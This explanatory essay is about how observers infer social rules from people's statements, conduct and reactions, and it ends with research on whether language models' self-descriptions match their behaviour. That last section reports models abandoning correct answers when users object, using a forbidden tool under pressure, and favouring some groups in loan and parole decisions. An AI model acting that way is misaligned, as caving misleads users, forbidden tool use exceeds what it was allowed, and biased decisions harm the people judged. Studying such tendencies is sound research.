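| Voting in the 1976 US presidential election | Official records | 27 of 1,417 voters denied having voted; 217 of 736 people who had neither registered nor voted claimed to have voted |
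| Sick leave in the past four and a half months | Employer's records | 192 of the 205 who had taken none were right, but only 74 of the 228 who had taken some |
| Signing a petition just over a year earlier | The petition | 56% of signers said they had signed |
| Whom they contacted most by teletype | Three weeks of logs | The true top contact was among the four they ranked highest only 52% of the time |
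| Who was looking after them (children) | Trained observers | Slightly under half of the answers agreed |

Bernard and colleagues concluded that "about half of what informants report is probably incorrect in some way". This is a rough estimate from very different studies, not a calculated average, and it counts small errors as well as large ones. Most of the studies tested memory for events, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all stated rules are false.

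The direction of the errors is more relevant here. In the voting figures, the errors favour the respectable answer. In one experiment, people leaving restaurants agreed more about what the waiters wore than about what the waitresses wore, although none of the restaurants had any waiters. They also described the music in more detail when there had been none. The experimenters suspected that people who remembered nothing specific fell back on what restaurants are usually like. Frank Cancian similarly found that people's mistakes about each other's careers in public office in Zinacantán, Mexico, tended to follow local norms. In *Cognitive Structure and Informant Accuracy*, Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987) could even predict the kinds of errors informants would make by using principles of how memory is organised.

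Bernard and colleagues observe that people can agree because they share an experience or because they share a norm, so asking more people does not necessarily reveal what they do. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) propose giving each informant's statement a probability of being correct. The more informants agree when questioned separately, the more likely their answer is to be what Romney and colleagues call the correct cultural response. This is a sensible way to find out the name of a plant. But Trobrianders questioned one by one would presumably all have condemned clan incest, so the correct cultural response would have been the ideal that Malinowski found people breaking.

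An unpublished study tried to separate what people remember from what they assume. Researchers asked people who had just attended a talk what colour the chalkboard was. It was blue, unlike every other chalkboard on the campus, but most people said green. The researchers then kept asking everyone whether they were sure. Those who had said blue stuck to it, and most of those who had said green quickly backed down. Pressing an informant may therefore reveal more than noting how confident they sound at first. It would probably work less well for moral rules, which people defend whether or not they keep them.

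### Bourdieu's objection to asking for the rule

Malinowski assumed that his informants knew how people really behaved but recited the ideal instead. If so, a franker informant or a longer friendship could solve the problem. In *Outline of a Theory of Practice* (1972), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who did fieldwork among the Kabyle of Algeria, argued that the problem was the question itself.

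In one of Bourdieu's examples, a Kabyle man who receives a gift must eventually give one back. If he does so at once, he seems to be refusing the relationship, and if he waits too long, he seems ungrateful. The right delay depends on who the two men are and their history with each other. He judges it by a feel he acquired growing up there, which Bourdieu called *habitus*, rather than by looking up a rule and applying it.

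When an anthropologist asks him what the rule is, he stands back from his own practice and theorises about it, which he doesn't do when he gives a present. His answer sounds like a legal code. He leaves out whatever seems too obvious to mention and anything he would rather not tell a stranger, and he favours the principles that his community honours in public. Bourdieu called such accounts *official*. He may believe everything he says, but he has made up a rule for something he does without following one.

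Kabyle men said that the best match for a man was his father's brother's daughter. Such marriages were uncommon, and families considered land, reputation, alliances and who was available when they arranged matches. But the official rule still affected how people presented a marriage, even when it had not determined their choice. If a couple were related through both men and women, the families could announce the connection through men, which was more honourable. If a girl had no other suitors, her cousin's family could marry her to him and take credit for doing their duty.

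Bourdieu's argument explains why an honest and intelligent informant can still give a misleading answer. In his view, people in most of social life are like a cyclist, whose movements merely fit an equation, rather than a chess player, who applies a rule. The argument's weakness is that a "feel for the game" is compatible with almost anything people do, so no behaviour could count against it unless an anthropologist first predicts what someone with a given habitus would do in a new case. The argument also applies mainly to requests for general rules. People can often answer a question about a particular event, such as "Why did your brother marry her?", in revealing detail.

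### Perhaps there is no hidden rule

Bourdieu still credits people with a shared skill. MacIver goes further in *There are no hidden rules*, a blog essay about workplaces and other social groups. Newcomers often feel that everyone else has a secret rule book and will punish them for breaking it. MacIver replies that nobody has one. Each person has picked up a slightly different idea of how to behave by watching and talking to others. People reward what they like and punish what they dislike, and the group settles into a pattern that most of them can tolerate. What someone can get away with depends on who objects and how powerful they are.

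On this view, someone who states "the rule" is describing a pattern they have observed, as a newcomer would, but with more practice. If a listener points out an exception, the speaker calls it a special case, and the reason given for that case turns out to have exceptions too. People say that lying is wrong, then excuse white lies, then excuse exaggerating their job performance. MacIver doubts that they had these exceptions in mind beforehand. They had accepted each one without noticing that it contradicted the rule.

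This is a plausible description of office life, but one of the arguments for it is weak. MacIver says that a hidden rule book would require people to meet in secret and agree on its contents. But English speakers share a rule for pronouncing plurals that they never met to agree on and that most of them can't state. Cattle ranchers in Shasta County, California, also settle disputes over stray animals by norms that nobody had to draw up in secret. A better test of whether people share a rule is whether they agree about new cases without conferring. Adults agree, for example, that the plural of the invented word "gutch" is "gutches". If colleagues disagree about whether an unusual remark in a meeting was rude, they probably share only some expectations.

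Jerolmack and Khan cite a similar argument from 1958, when John Dean and William Whyte described a young housewife who told an interviewer that she believed in careful budgeting. She then went shopping with a friend she felt competitive with and bought a dress she had not budgeted for. Dean and Whyte saw no sense in asking which was her real attitude, because both the opinion and the purchase were products of their situations. Even so, something in her makes her spend more with this friend than she would alone, and an observer could discover it by varying who she shops with. She may have no short rule about money that applies everywhere, but her spending could still follow a pattern that depends on where she is and who she is with.

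### What statements are still evidence of

The *attitudinal fallacy*, as Jerolmack and Khan call it, is the mistake of inferring what people do in a situation from what they say about it. Statements sometimes predict behaviour well. In research on voting, the match between the two has been as high as 0.85. Jerolmack and Khan don't dismiss interviews, but where nobody has checked for such a match, they want researchers to claim only that they have learned what people say and think they do.

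What people say about their conduct can be informative even when it doesn't match what they do. In the 1950s, the sociologist Warriner studied a small Kansas town where people said publicly that drinking was wrong, though many of them drank moderately at home. Warriner did not regard them as liars. They wanted their public conduct to match the town's shared morality, and they voted to keep the town officially dry. Their statements were therefore a good guide to how they voted, but not to what they did at home. When Dean asked factory workers how often they attended union meetings, they exaggerated. He thought that many had unconsciously answered a different question, such as how often they ought to attend. Their answers were poor evidence of attendance but quite good evidence that they considered it a duty.

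Excuses are similarly informative. The Kerala farmers said that male calves were sickly, not that their lives were worthless, which suggests they expected blame for letting a healthy calf die. MacIver's colleagues who explain why a particular lie doesn't count also treat lying as needing an explanation.

The Trobrianders' stated horror of clan incest also helps to explain behaviour that would be puzzling if the rule were only to be discreet. If nobody had cared about the ban, couples would have had no reason to hide, an accusation would not have been an insult, and people would hardly have bothered to learn spells against the consequences of breaking it. The ban did not stop the affairs, but it influenced how people conducted them and how an enemy could use knowledge of them.

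## Approval, punishment and puzzlement as evidence of a rule

Trobriand Islanders did little about affairs within the clan until somebody denounced one in public. Their reaction to the denunciation is also evidence about their rule. It shows how people respond to someone else's breach, whereas the evidence considered so far concerned what people say the rule is and whether they keep it themselves. They may punish the offender, grumble, or fail to understand what the offender is doing.

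### Habits and social rules

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used such reactions to distinguish rules from habits. In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he compared a group that usually goes to the cinema on Saturday nights with a group whose men bare their heads in church. In both groups, most people do the same thing most of the time. An observer who only counted cinema tickets and bare heads would find no difference in kind between the two regularities.

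Hart found three differences between a group's habits and its rules. First, a group has a habit if its members behave alike, even if nobody objects when one of them doesn't. Where there is a rule, people treat a departure from it as a fault and press the offender to conform. Second, they regard the departure as a good reason for criticism, and so do most of the people they criticise. Third, at least some members must see the behaviour as a standard for the whole group, which Hart called the *internal aspect* of rules. Chess players, for example, all move the queen in the same way, but they also have views about how everyone ought to move it, and they express those views when somebody gets it wrong, including themselves.

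People who accept a rule may feel bound by it, but Hart thought they could also accept it without any sense of compulsion. An observer should therefore look for criticism, demands and admissions of fault rather than a particular feeling. Hart did not specify how many people must react in these ways, or how often, and he thought this no more worrying than the question of how many hairs a man can have and still be bald.

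Rule-breakers' admissions of fault matter as much as other people's criticism. Suppose a school bully hits anyone who sits on a certain bench. The other children soon keep away, and an observer would record that sitting there is regularly punished. But neither the children who get hit nor their friends think that sitting there is wrong, so on Hart's account the school has no rule about the bench.

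Hart argued against the theory that law consists of the orders of a sovereign whom people habitually obey. He imagined a king, Rex, whose subjects have obeyed him for years. When Rex dies and his son gives a first order, nobody yet has a habit of obeying the son. If the subjects only had a habit of obeying Rex, the son has no right to their obedience, and an observer has no particular reason to expect it. If they accept a rule that the eldest son succeeds, the son's first order is law at once and they will probably obey it. Two populations with identical records of obeying Rex may therefore treat his son differently. An observer could tell them apart while Rex was still alive by watching how people react to someone who denies the son's claim to the throne.

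### Stray cattle in Shasta County

In *Order Without Law* (1991), the law professor Robert Ellickson called routine sanctions against people caught breaking a rule "the best, and always sufficient, evidence that a rule is operative" (quoted in McAdams and Rasmusen, *Norms in Law and Economics*, 2005). By "operative" he meant that the rule is in force in a group, which can be true even if the rule doesn't guide a particular member. In a village that shuns people who don't repay loans, someone might repay hers only because she likes the lender.

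Ellickson had earlier studied cattle ranchers and their neighbours in northern California and published the results in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986). He chose Shasta County because its law on stray cattle varied from place to place. On "open range", which covered most of the countryside, a rancher did not have to pay for damage his cattle did by accident on unfenced land. On "closed range", he had to pay however careful he had been. The county's elected board had closed the range in particular areas dozens of times since 1945.

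Ellickson found that closing the range did not change how these neighbours dealt with fences and strays, as it should have done if the law had guided them. He conducted 73 interviews, most in the summer of 1982, with landowners and with people such as judges, insurance adjusters and fence contractors. All 28 landowners told him that someone else's animals had got onto their land at least once. A specialist he hired compared aerial photographs taken shortly before one closure and seven years after it, and found nothing in the pattern of land use that cast doubt on his conclusions.

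The neighbours followed a code of their own and hardly ever went to a lawyer. Someone who found a stray rang the owner, who apologised and fetched it. If fetching it was awkward, the finder might feed it for months without asking for money. In return, an owner was expected not to be careless about fences or slow to collect his animals. If he was, his neighbours gossiped about him, which usually produced an apology. If it didn't, they might drive the animal somewhere hard to reach, threaten to injure it, or injure it.

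The ranchers also misdescribed the law. They said that on open range "the motorist buys the cow", meaning that a driver who hits a cow must compensate its owner, and that closing the range would make the rancher pay instead. Closing the range actually makes almost no difference to who pays for a collision. One underinsured couple lost $100,000 after a motorist hit three of their cattle on open range. The false belief did affect some of the ranchers' conduct, because it led them to fight proposed closures. But what they did to a careless neighbour was better evidence of how they dealt with stray cattle than their account of the law.

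However, Ellickson mostly heard about these sanctions in interviews rather than seeing them himself, so his evidence is largely self-report. He suspected a few landowners of distorting past events to make themselves look better. He had also sought out people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over closures. But he often heard several versions of the same incident and could compare them, which is harder to do with statements of a general rule.

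The word "routine" in his claim is also a problem, because much of the ranchers' code is about not reacting. They believe in "live and let live" and keep a rough mental account of who owes whom. A man who has put up with his neighbour's strays may later expect help with a fence. An observer who saw him let the strays eat his grass for two months without complaining might conclude that no rule applied, and then mistake the help for a favour.

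### Punishment without disapproval

McAdams and Rasmusen agree that bystanders who punish someone usually disapprove of what that person did, but argue that they need not. In game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, people can punish an act that none of them disapproves of. Suppose everyone in an office snubs anyone who wears red, and also anyone who doesn't join in the snubbing. No one minds red, but each person snubs a colleague in a red jumper because they expect to be snubbed otherwise. The expectation stays correct because everyone acts on it.

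McAdams and Rasmusen call a pattern of behaviour a *norm* only if people's beliefs about right and wrong help support it. Otherwise they call it a *convention*. Conventions can turn into norms. Once everybody expects motorists to drive on the right, people come to think that someone who drives on the left is immoral as well as foolish.

The office in the example does have a rule against red, and newcomers have reason to learn it, so the example weakens Ellickson's claim less than it might seem to. But Hart's internal aspect requires that people think the rule is right, and the snubs don't show whether anybody does. An observer could find out by asking people privately, or by seeing how they treat a colleague in red when nobody else is around.

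A penalty can also serve purposes other than upholding a rule. Singh and Garfield (2022) concluded that among the Mentawai, a people of Indonesia, established penalties serve more to restore cooperation between two people than to enforce norms. Someone who pays a neighbour he has wronged may be mending a relationship they both need. The payment is evidence that the two agree one owed the other something, but weaker evidence that the rest of the community would have insisted on it.

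People can also keep a rule when nobody would punish them for breaking it. McAdams and Rasmusen distinguish the disapproval of others, which a wrongdoer can avoid by keeping the act secret, from guilt, which she may feel even if nobody finds out. If guilt kept every member of a group from breaking a rule, an observer would see no breaches and therefore no sanctions.

### A harvest rule that hardly anyone enforces

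Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, describe a rule that people follow although they dislike it and expect little trouble for breaking it. The Derung are a small farming people in Yunnan, southern China. In the village of Dizhengdang, households often farm a plot together and share the crop. By tradition each household gets the same amount, even if one has sent two workers and another only one. New roads and the loss of farmland have made land and labour more valuable, so the tradition now puts households that contribute more at a disadvantage.

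Minhua Yan lived in the village for 14 months, and the team collected information from 92 people who made their households' farming decisions. Of the 31 real partnerships they recorded that had divided a harvest, 20 had divided it equally by household. The true proportion was probably higher, because the researchers had looked especially for exceptions. Yet when they asked 33 decision-makers to choose a rule for the whole village, 19 chose division by labour and only 13 chose the traditional rule.

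The researchers then ran an *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers paired players randomly and anonymously, and each pair had to divide 50 jin (25 kg) of rice as if it were a shared harvest. In the more revealing version, the proposer's household had supplied two workers and the responder's had supplied one. The responder would get 25 jin if the rice were divided equally between the households, or about 17 if it were divided by labour.

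| What the researchers measured in this version | Result |
|---|---|
| What proposers offered | 12 of 21 offered exactly half, and one offered more |
| What proposers thought was best | 15 of 21 preferred division by labour, but 9 of those 15 offered half |
| What players in both versions thought was best | 52 of 72 said division by labour, and 13 said equal shares |
| What they guessed most villagers preferred | 51 of 72 correctly guessed division by labour |
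| Responders willing to accept 25 jin | 19 of 20 |
| Responders willing to accept 17 jin | 19 of 20 |

Most of the proposers who offered half did not think it was the best division. Most players also knew that other villagers didn't like the tradition, so a mistaken belief that they did cannot explain the offers. Responders were just as willing to accept a division by labour, although the researchers did not ask proposers whether they knew this. Eight proposers preferred division by labour, expected most others to prefer it too, and still offered half. All eight said they were following tradition, and one explained, "When we do things, we do what we have always been doing."

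Outside the game, few people expected punishment. Yan and colleagues asked 24 people who had contributed more than their partners what would happen if they proposed taking more than an equal share. Eleven thought the partner would accept without being upset, and four expected a refusal, hurt feelings or the end of the partnership. Seven said they would never propose it and refused to guess, and two could not say. When asked how other villagers would regard someone who proposed dividing by labour, 57 of 60 people either did not know or thought nobody would care. Two thought villagers would find the person calculating and laughable.

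These answers predict how people would react to greed, which villagers may rarely have seen. When real partnerships divided unequally, the extra nearly always went to the other household, and some farmers forced additional crops into a protesting partner's basket. Someone proposed a bigger share for their own household in only one of these partnerships, and there the partner had suggested the same. The predictions could therefore be wrong, as employers' predictions about whom they would call back were. The seven who refused to guess may also have felt the rule most strongly.

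The game is better evidence because the responders had to say which offers they would accept. But the researchers knew what each proposer had offered, and some proposers may have wanted to look generous. Also, people gave "tradition" as a reason afterwards, and a proposer who simply disliked inequality might have given the same reason. Yan and colleagues answer that sharing equally among *workers* is a form of equality too. A good further test would be to run the game in the Derung villages downstream, where the tradition was to divide by worker. If players there offered 17 jin, a general preference for equality between households could not explain why players upstream offered 25.

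The study shows that an absence of sanctions is poor evidence that no rule guides people. This does not refute Ellickson, who said that sanctions are sufficient evidence of a rule, not that every rule has them. The study also does not fit neatly with Hart's distinction between habits and rules. Villagers hardly criticise anyone for departing from the tradition, so on Hart's account it looks more like a habit. Yet they can state it, and they applied it to an imaginary harvest with an anonymous partner. It seems that a rule can guide most members of a group without being a rule *of* the group in Hart's sense.

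The proposers' opinions about the best division were only weakly related to their offers (rank correlation of 0.26). An outsider would have predicted the offers better by asking what people in the village do than by asking what they should do.

### When people are baffled

Some breaches leave people more baffled than angry. Quine described how linguists can use this reaction. A grammarian builds new sentences on the pattern of ones she has heard speakers use, then tries them out on a speaker. If he answers casually, she provisionally counts the sentence as well formed. If he responds only with bewilderment, she has reason to doubt the pattern.

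Grammarians accept some sentences that puzzle people, however, so bewilderment can't be the whole test. Quine's example, from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, is "This stone is thinking about Vienna". Quine's grammarian therefore looks for the simplest rules that admit the sentences speakers are comfortable with and exclude those that baffle them most. Those rules then determine whether the sentences in between count as grammatical. To keep the rules simple, she may even discard a sentence she has heard someone use, though Quine thought she should not do this often.

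One way to tell whether a sentence is ungrammatical or merely odd is to change the story around it. Carnap's sentence would be ordinary in a fairy tale about a homesick stone, but "Vienna stone about this thinking is" would be ungrammatical in any story. A sentence can also break a rule of grammar without puzzling anyone. Everyone understands "he go", so a teacher knows what the pupil meant and can correct it.

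The sociologist Harold Garfinkel tried to cause bewilderment in ordinary life by having students press friends and relatives to explain their most commonplace remarks during otherwise normal conversations (*Studies in Ethnomethodology*, 1967). Twenty-three students reported 25 conversations. When a woman mentioned that she had had a flat tyre, a student in her car pool asked what she meant. She looked stunned, then replied angrily that it was a crazy question. When a man greeted a student with "How are you?", the student asked whether he meant health, money, school work or peace of mind. He turned red and said he had only been trying to be polite. Another student's fiancée treated the questions as sensible for about a minute and a half, then grew nervous, demanded that the questions stop, and hid her face behind a magazine.

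Garfinkel had used noughts and crosses in an earlier series of experiments. The experimenter let the other player go first, then rubbed out that player's mark, moved it to a different square and took a turn as if nothing had happened. Most players objected or asked for an explanation. Those who kept trying to see it as ordinary noughts and crosses tended to be more upset than those who decided it was a joke or a new game.

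In Harold Garfinkel's best-known exercise, students went home and acted like boarders for between fifteen minutes and an hour. They were polite and formal, avoided personal remarks and spoke only when spoken to. Most families were astonished, and some accused the student of being selfish or rude. When one student asked his mother, in front of her friends, whether she minded if he had a snack, she pointed out that he had been helping himself for years. Relatives suggested that students were ill, had been working too hard or had quarrelled with a fiancée.

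If Garfinkel had asked these families to list their rules, probably none of them would have mentioned that a son should *not* ask permission to open the fridge. Bourdieu noticed that people who explain their customs leave out what seems too obvious to mention, but a breach can reveal it. Garfinkel called such expectations "seen but unnoticed". Puzzlement is therefore most useful for finding rules that nobody has thought to state, whereas people can usually name the rules they regularly punish others for breaking.

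These exercises are rather weak evidence about any particular rule, though. Garfinkel regarded them more as demonstrations than as proper experiments. The students reported on their own friends and families, with no comparison group. Persistent questions might annoy anyone, whatever they are about, so other students could have asked just as many sensible questions for comparison, such as where the tyre went flat and whether the woman had a spare. Her reaction also doesn't show which expectation failed. She may have expected everyone to know what a flat tyre is, expected sympathy, or suspected that the student was making fun of her. If she would have answered a small child patiently, her expectation was probably about what another adult may pretend not to know.

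### Four combinations of reactions

People can find an action puzzling without punishing it, or punish it without finding it puzzling.

| | People punish or criticise it | People let it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **They find it puzzling** | A son behaves like a boarder at home. His family expects something else of him and holds him to it. | Someone remarks that a stone is thinking about Vienna. The remark conflicts with what people believe about stones, but breaks no rule that they enforce. |
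| **They find it understandable** | A rancher leaves his bull on a neighbour's land for weeks. His neighbours can guess why, and they still demand that he fetch it. | A Derung farmer proposes dividing the harvest by labour. Nobody is baffled or cross, although most people do otherwise. |

Whether people find a punished act puzzling seems to depend largely on whether they can see a motive for it. Everyone understands laziness, so nobody wonders why the rancher has left his bull where it is. The son gains nothing by acting like a boarder at home, so his family looks for an illness or a quarrel to explain it. Breaking a rule that defines an activity is especially puzzling. A player who moves her opponent's mark in noughts and crosses is not making a move in that game, even a bad one, and her opponent can't tell what she is trying to do. If she sneaks in an extra mark while he is looking away,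 he understands that she is trying to win and calls it cheating.

The bottom right-hand cell is the hardest to interpret. It includes actions that break a rule nobody enforces and actions that break no rule, such as going to the cinema on a Friday instead of a Saturday. To distinguish them, an observer needs to see what people choose when following the supposed rule would mean giving something up, as it did in the ultimatum game.

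Reactions also depend on who is reacting. If the loan officer turns down people from certain postcodes, colleagues who notice may shrug, whereas a regulator would fine the bank. These reactions are evidence of what the branch tolerates and what the regulator demands, but they don't show whether the postcodes influenced her.

### Calculating which rule is likely

An observer can combine people's conduct and reactions in one calculation with Bayes' theorem, a formula for revising one's confidence in competing explanations. To compare a rule with a habit, she multiplies the odds she started with by a ratio:

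odds of a rule after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if there is a rule) / P(evidence if there is only a habit)

Suppose 90% of men take off their hats when they enter a certain building, and an observer starts by thinking a rule and a habit equally likely. If both explanations predict the 90% figure, seeing a thousand men take off their hats leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The observer can learn more from how people react to the men who keep their hats on. Suppose somebody reproaches such a man 30% of the time if there is a rule, but only 1% of the time if there is just a habit, because strangers are occasionally rude. A single reproach then multiplies the odds of a rule by 0.30/0.01, or 30. Each man who keeps his hat on without being reproached multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71. Ten such men multiply them by about 0.03, which roughly cancels one reproach.

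The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) cites research in which people outside the laboratory seldom accepted a loss to punish an offence against someone else when nobody was watching. If the men treat hats as the Derung treat harvests, there may be hardly any reproaches, and the observer will wrongly become confident that there is no rule. She could add "a tradition that nobody enforces" to her list of explanations, but she would need other evidence to test it, such as whether men still bare their heads when the building is freezing.

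She also has to work out what the reproaches are for. Suppose there have been 100 cattle trespasses in a district, and in five of them the owner was slow to collect his animals. Neighbours complained about three of those five and none of the others. These complaints fit both a rule against all trespass and a narrower rule against leaving strays uncollected. But if every trespass were a breach and neighbours complained about three at random, the chance that all three would fall among the five slow owners is about 1 in 16,000, whereas under the narrower rule it is certain. By what psychologists call the *size principle*, examples give the most support to the narrowest rule that covers them all, provided that they are roughly a random sample of breaches.

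The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues think that people learn moral rules in much this way. Heyes reports that they have used Bayesian models and experiments to explain why people tend to interpret rules as about actions rather than consequences. If every wrongdoer a child hears about has dropped litter, "don't drop litter" fits the examples more tightly than "don't let litter lie around", which would also forbid walking past it. But this method, like the auditor's invented loan applications, can only compare rules that somebody has thought of.

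### Whether the rules are in people's heads

A rule might perfectly predict both a group's conduct and its reactions without being in anybody's mind. Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed in 2006 that people's minds do contain such rules. In their model, humans are born with a mechanism that works out the local norms from other people's behaviour. A second mechanism stores these norms as a list of rules and makes people want to follow them and punish those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* points out that theories of this kind can include mental states quite unlike ordinary beliefs and desires, so a stored rule can be tacit.

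Cecilia Heyes objects that this definition leaves unclear what a stored rule is. The most familiar rules are spoken or written statements. If mental rules are sentences in the head, the definition assumes an answer that research is supposed to discover. If they are not, nobody has explained what makes them rules rather than some other kind of mental state. She suggests starting with three types of behaviour (complying, enforcing, and commenting on what people ought to do) and investigating what produces each.

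Heyes thinks young children comply with rules and enforce them through general learning processes that many animals share. A Victorian child who got smiles for standing up when an adult came in would eventually do it automatically. Enforcement could be simpler still, because people and animals tend to like what is familiar and feel uneasy about the unexpected. A child who feels uneasy about someone's odd behaviour will be less friendly to that person, which discourages the behaviour even if the child has no rule in mind and does not intend to punish anyone. Heyes thinks children learn to think in explicit rules later, mainly by talking with other people.

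She supports this with evidence that people confuse what is common with what is right. In one study, children aged four to thirteen learned that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music. They disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed". We would expect this if unfamiliar behaviour makes children uneasy. But a child who was looking for rules might respond in the same way, because common practice is a reasonable clue to what the rules are.

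If Heyes is right, sanctions are weaker evidence of a mental rule than the office example suggests. The people who snub colleagues for wearing red know what they are snubbing them for, but on her account some enforcement needs no such knowledge. Her theory might also help explain why Garfinkel's subjects were so often baffled and angry at the same time, since both reactions could begin as unease about something unexpected.

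Other researchers asked what people could be complying with or enforcing, if not rules. In her reply, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (2022), Heyes defines compliance as the part of someone's behaviour that other people's reactions maintain, and enforcement as the reactions that maintain it. These definitions do not require anyone to have a rule in mind, but they have the strange consequence that the Derung are not complying with anything if nobody's reactions keep them dividing the harvest by household. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* (2022), study "normative regularities", which are patterns that a community's behaviour maintains by encouraging conformity or discouraging breaches. Their definition also seems to exclude the Derung.

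Heyes also argues that, whichever definition researchers choose, they can easily assume that what is in people's minds fully explains a group's ban on spitting if they call both a "rule". She compares this to explaining the size of a group by its members' beliefs about its size. Those beliefs may affect who joins or leaves, but a full explanation must also include the group's history and circumstances.

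Schmidt, Vaish and Rakoczy (2023) accept many of Heyes's criticisms of inborn norm systems but think she underestimates small children. They cite experiments in which two- and three-year-olds objected selectively to other people's actions, taking account of, for example, whether the players had agreed on a game's rules and whether an unfamiliar use of an object was correct within a pretend game. Many of these experiments controlled for how familiar the actions were, so unease about the unfamiliar can't explain the results by itself. Heyes replies that this research has mostly tried to confirm one theory instead of testing it against a rival with different predictions.

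Evans's idea of looking for shared states suggests a test. Suppose an experimenter tells a child once that in their game the blue block now goes inside the box and not on top. She might immediately start putting it inside, object when a puppet puts it on top, and explain why the puppet is wrong. A single state would then probably be causing all three behaviours, and it would be reasonable to call that state a rule. But if she changes her own play immediately and keeps objecting for many games when the puppet puts the block inside, her compliance and her enforcement probably depend on separate habits.

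## Whether language models' statements about themselves match their behaviour

Researchers can fine-tune a language model to follow a known rule using examples alone. They can then check that its new decisions follow the rule and ask the model what the rule is.

### Choosing a condo as Macbeth

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this with two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented a shopping task for each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Thor buying a refrigerator. Each task had five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, and they gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher weighted total, the same calculation that Morris and colleagues fitted to people choosing homes. A negative weight means the character prefers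 less of that attribute, so a Macbeth with a weight of −70 for floor area would tend to choose the smaller condo.

The models learned from 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. Each example showed the options and the character's choice, but never the weights. The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices per character and worked out the weights it was using. These correlated with the random weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well, though not perfectly.

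For the self-reports, the researchers asked each model to imagine being the character choosing between two options and to give only its weights. They did this in new conversations, so the model could not see its earlier choices and infer the weights from them.

| Reported weights compared with the weights in use (*r*) | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports by the untrained model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
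| Random preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The untrained models served as a control. They could rely only on common sense, such as the idea that most people like high ceilings, which does not help in guessing random weights. Their answers were almost unrelated to the weights that the trained models used, so training on choices alone must have enabled the trained models to describe their new preferences.

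A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), so many individual reports were far from the correct weights. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report their weights, showing them the correct weights for half the characters and testing them on the other half. This raised the correlations to about 0.75, which accounts for about 56% of the variation.

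The transfer test used choices by 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The models had no training on these choices and relied on whatever preferences they already attributed to the characters, labelled "native" in the table. Training in self-report also improved the models' reports of these preferences. This is encouraging for training models to explain themselves, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense can again help with the reports. Another model might also guess that a poor ex-convict would care about price. Some of the improvement could come from learning to turn sensible guesses into suitable numbers.

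Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to choose in a certain way may, as a side effect, have trained it to describe itself as choosing that way. The descriptions would then be true without the model having examined how it chooses, and they could become false if something later changed the choices but not the descriptions.

### Predicting one's own answers

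Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, had already tested whether a model's self-descriptions still match its behaviour after such changes. They fine-tuned a model to correctly predict features of answers it had not yet given, such as whether it would continue a series with an even number, or what the second letter of its reply would be. They then changed its behaviour with more fine-tuning, which included no statements about the change. The model predicted its new behaviour rather than its old behaviour.

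One experiment compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model, the observer baseline. Both models learned from the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then predicted its answers on new tasks. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model.

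This ability had narrow limits. Before the training, models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, but it did not enable models to predict features of long outputs, such as stories. A model could also succeed by silently working out its answer and reading off the second letter, which would show that it can predict its output but not that it can identify the reasons for it.

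According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although none of the examples had described them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to a model's weights is enough to produce this kind of self-description, and that the internal patterns behind it are specific to each domain.

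Models trained to write insecure code can report that their code is insecure, but results like this one of Betley's may have a less impressive explanation. The text the models originally learned from may already connect such code with people describing it as dangerous, so training on the code could also make the models more likely to describe it that way. This objection has little force against the experiment with random weights, because presumably no text connects Macbeth with a dislike of large condos.

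### Tendencies that nobody trained in

Users and developers mostly want to know about tendencies that nobody deliberately gave a model, such as how readily it gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict such tendencies in themselves. It covers nine models but counts them as twelve, because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appear twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off.

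Researchers measured how often a model showed each of nine kinds of behaviour under different conditions. In the test of whether a model gives in to objections, the conditions were exam subjects. The model answered 20 questions in each subject, a simulated user objected, and the researchers recorded how often the model abandoned a correct answer. They then described the situation to the model and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer.

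The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates across conditions. A model scores well if it predicts higher rates for the subjects in which it gives in more often, even if all its predictions are too low. If it predicts the same rate for every subject, it scores zero.

| What the researchers measured | Direct self-report | Shown the exact items, asked about itself | Shown the exact items, asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact items |
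|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring some groups in decisions such as loans and parole | −0.11 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Answering exam questions correctly | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Abandoning a correct answer when a user objects | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
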